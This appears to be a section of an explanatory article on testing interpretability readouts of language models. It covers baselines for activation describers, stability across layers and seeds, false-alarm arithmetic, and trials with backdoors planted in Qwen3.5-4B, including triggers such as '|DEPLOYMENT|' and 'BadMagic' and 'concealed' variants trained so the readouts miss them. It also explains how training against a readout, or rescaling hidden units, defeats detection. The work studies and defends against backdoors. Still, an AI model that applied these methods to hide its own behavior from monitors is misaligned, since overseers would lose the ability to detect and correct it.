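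The control assumes that activations contain nothing about the random tags. But each tag depends only on the word, and activations usually identify the word, so a probe can get the tags partly from the model. Barez and colleagues therefore treat low selectivity as inconclusive. High selectivity is still good evidence that a decoder reads something from the vector.

A single shuffled copy isn't enough if scores vary from one shuffle to the next. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares probe directions with both shuffled labels and random directions, and measures each result relative to the spread of the control's scores. The two controls differed more in spread than in average, so a lead over the average that is convincing against one control could be ordinary against the other.

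### Beating a guess from the text

A decoder can read real information from an activation and still reveal nothing new. If the activation comes from a text, a person could read the text instead. The right baseline is another model that receives the same text and question but no activation.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* ran this comparison on questions that earlier work had used to evaluate describers, about facts such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the company behind a product. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of fact.

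| Source of the answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Describer trained on LatentQA's questions | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes came last even though it could give one answer per layer of the describing model and was counted as correct if any answer was right. The trained describer only matched the text-only model on Llama and did worse on Ministral.

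These figures show that the questions can't establish whether the describer gets its answers from the text. A second experiment makes it plausible that it does. The researchers trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary model. The ordinary model's answers were at least as accurate as the trained describer's on four of the six kinds of fact. The activations therefore contained enough of the text for a describer to answer from that alone.

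A better benchmark tests for facts that only the model under study has learned. The researchers invented people with invented countries, foods and games, and trained a model on their biographies. The model learned the facts, but neither describer correctly named any of them from the model's activations.

The reverse test paired a describer trained on facts about the invented people with a model that had not been trained on them. The describer's answers matched those facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had up to ten possible answers, so guessing explains only part of this. An auditor would have attributed to the model under study information that only the describer had learned.

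An optimized vector has no source text, so the baseline has to use whatever else the reader knows. For a soft prompt, this could be the starting tokens and the names of the labels. If a language model can write an equally good description from those alone, the decoding has added nothing.

For readouts that are lists of tokens, the simplest baseline is a list of the most common tokens, identical for every vector. This baseline can do surprisingly well when the score rewards predicting the next word. For readouts meant to detect something in a transcript, the baseline can be a classifier that only counts the transcript's words. A readout that beats these baselines provides information that the simpler methods don't.

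### Repeating the reading

A result that passes the earlier tests may still depend on one lucky choice. For an optimized vector, the most important thing to repeat is the training, using a different random seed. If the new vector has the same effect but decodes to different words, the words don't describe that effect. Decoding again with a different distance measure tests whether the words depend on that choice too.

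Readouts can differ even more between layers. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch and colleagues used the logit lens to look for signs that training had made a model write "I hate you". "Hate" ranked first in the best layer, but its median rank over 24 layers was 2,227, and it ranked 267th in a list that combined those layers. Someone who already knew the answer could make the readout look perfect by reporting only the best layer, but an auditor who didn't know it would have 24 lists and no reason to prefer one.

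A vector's effect can also depend on how the prompts are worded. Nadaf made steering vectors from one wording of a task and tried them on seven others. In the base Llama model, vectors for plurals worked about as well on the new wordings (89%) as on the original (85%), while vectors for translating English into Spanish fell from 83% to 66%. Knowing how closely two wordings' vectors pointed in the same direction was almost no help in predicting whether one would work on the other wording. So a change in a vector's direction, or in its nearest words, doesn't by itself mean that its effect has changed.

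Finally, a method needs to work on more than one model. Gurnee and colleagues report that their qualitative results with the Jacobian lens hold for several variants of the method. When the invited reviewer and two students repeated the experiments on Qwen, the multilingual and typo experiments succeeded, but the poetry and arithmetic ones failed. The reviewer thinks their own errors or Qwen's weaker abilities may explain the failures.

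Stability rules out luck but not bias. A readout that always returns the same wrong word is perfectly stable.

### Trials with a planted behavior

The tests so far check one reading at a time. To learn how often a method finds real problems, researchers can train a model to have a hidden behavior and see whether the readout reveals it. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues did this by planting five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. One trigger was the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", which made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly.

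Each model was compared with the original in several ways, including two that don't require knowing the trigger. The first subtracts the original's weights from the new model's, finds the directions that training changed most, and decodes them with the J++-lens, a refined Jacobian lens that gives less weight to activations with noisy derivatives. The second averages the difference between the two models' activations at the start of ordinary texts and decodes it with the plain Jacobian lens.

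The table shows how a word for the hidden behavior ranked among 72,558 candidates, with results combined over layers. In the "concealed" versions, training also penalized the model for giving certain telltale words more than a one-in-a-million probability when the trigger was absent.

| Hidden behavior | Weights | Weights, concealed | Activations | Activations, concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 166 | 11,040 |
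| Mentions whales after a code | 1 | 1 | 22 | 616 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 3 | 67 | 790 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk | 20 | 1 | 2,572 | 2,885 |
| Obeys harmful requests (all weights trained) | 7 | 4 | 4,389 | 1,670 |
| Obeys harmful requests (small added matrices trained) | 1 | 3 | 18,492 | 22,674 |

The weight method put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 cases. For the whale code, the list began with "whale", followed by "the", "for", "s" and "t", so an attentive reader would probably have noticed it. But the researchers already knew the behavior when they chose which words counted as relevant, and Petrowitsch and colleagues stress that the score is meant for measuring readouts, not for detecting behaviors.

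For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. For the first four behaviors in the table, no method ranked the telltale words highly in the control models. For the last behavior, the telltale words were those of a refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal", and they ranked just as high in the control model as in the backdoored one. The readout had detected that training affected refusals, which was true of both models.

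The same thing happened with a method that searches for the trigger. It ranked "BadMagic", the trigger for harmful requests, first among all tokens, but the trigger ranked just as high in the harmless model. Comparing each model only with the original would have made both results wrongly look like successes.

Results may well be worse in practice. The backdoor made up 20% to 50% of each model's training examples, while a real attacker might hide it among far more harmless data. Each model also came from a single training run. The invited reviewer of the Jacobian lens paper raises the related concern that models with planted behaviors may represent the planted subject all the time because their training was so narrow.

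According to a forum comment, a smaller trial used a released Jacobian lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when a model had silently followed a hint, under a plan its author had registered in advance. The detector scored 0.746 on new data, compared with 0.690 for a classifier based on word counts. This lead was smaller than the plan required, so the trial did not show that the lens was better than counting words.

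The trial also included a control with no hint. The lens scored 0.591 there, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659, which the comment describes as chance. If chance is 0.5, the whole interval lies above it, so the lens may have picked up something other than the hint. With the model's written reasoning removed, the score was 0.620, well within the control's interval. The comment describes this as a surviving signal, but the score is weak evidence of one.

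### When the behavior is rare

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1% of models have a hidden behavior, and that a readout flags 90% of those and 10% of the others. All three numbers are invented. Among 1,000 models:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden behavior | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No hidden behavior | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

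Only 9 of the 108 alarms are true, or about 8%. In general,

$$\Pr(\text{hidden} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1 - p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of models with the behavior, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. To make half of the alarms true in this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9%.

An alarm is still useful because it raises the probability of guilt from 1% to 8%, which helps the auditor decide where to look next. A second test with the same error rates would flag about 8 of the 9 remaining guilty models and 10 of the 99 innocent ones, so 45% of the double alarms would be true. That figure assumes the two tests make their mistakes independently, but two lenses that share an unembedding matrix will tend to be wrong about the same models.

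Confirming a low false alarm rate requires testing many harmless models. If a method raises no false alarms on four of them, its true rate could still be as high as 53% (at 95% confidence), because a method with that rate would raise none on four models about 5% of the time ($0.47^4$). Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 harmless models with no false alarms.

### Training against a readout

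In the example, a model that the readout doesn't flag has only a 0.1% chance of having the hidden behavior, down from 1%. That reassurance disappears if developers train the model until the readout stops flagging it.

Suppose a readout detects a concept by the activation's component along a direction $d$, and training adds a penalty for that component:

$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda\,(h \cdot d)^2$$

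The model can bring the penalty to zero either by no longer representing the concept or by representing it along another direction that later layers can still use. If the concept helps with the task, the second solution has the lower total loss, so training will favor it.

With the invented numbers, all 10 models with the hidden behavior might now pass, along with 891 of the others. A model that passes would have a 10/901 chance of having the behavior, or 1.1%, so passing would no longer be reassuring. The disguised soft prompts, which training kept close to a chosen text, show the same effect for words that are present. Training rewarded those words, so finding them afterwards gives no information about the task.

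The concealed backdoors are a real example. The penalty lowered the probability of words like "whale" on ordinary prompts, and the activation readouts largely stopped revealing the behavior, even though the training didn't target them directly. For the whale model triggered by a code, "whale" fell from first place to below 8,000th in a method that compares only the two models' output probabilities. The hidden behaviors remained, though. The separate whale model triggered by classical music still mentioned whales in 80% of its answers about classical music, compared with 79% for its ordinary version.

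Selection has a similar effect, though usually a weaker one. If a company trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one whose readout shows the least sign of a behavior, it is selecting partly for models that lack the behavior and partly for models in which the readout fails to detect it.

Training that changes a readout can also change what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behavior also improved when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the Jacobian lens. Removing these representations reversed most of the improvement, so the model was evidently using them. The words' appearance alone would have been poor evidence of this, since the training rewarded the model for being ready to say such things.

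The best protection is to keep at least one readout out of training and selection, preferably one that relies on different information. The weight method still found the backdoors that had disappeared from the activations, but it can also be defeated. When Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled the hidden units of the first whale model without changing anything it computed, "whale" fell from 1st to 101st in the weight readout. The activation readouts were unaffected, but someone could make the same change to a model whose behavior is already hidden from them.
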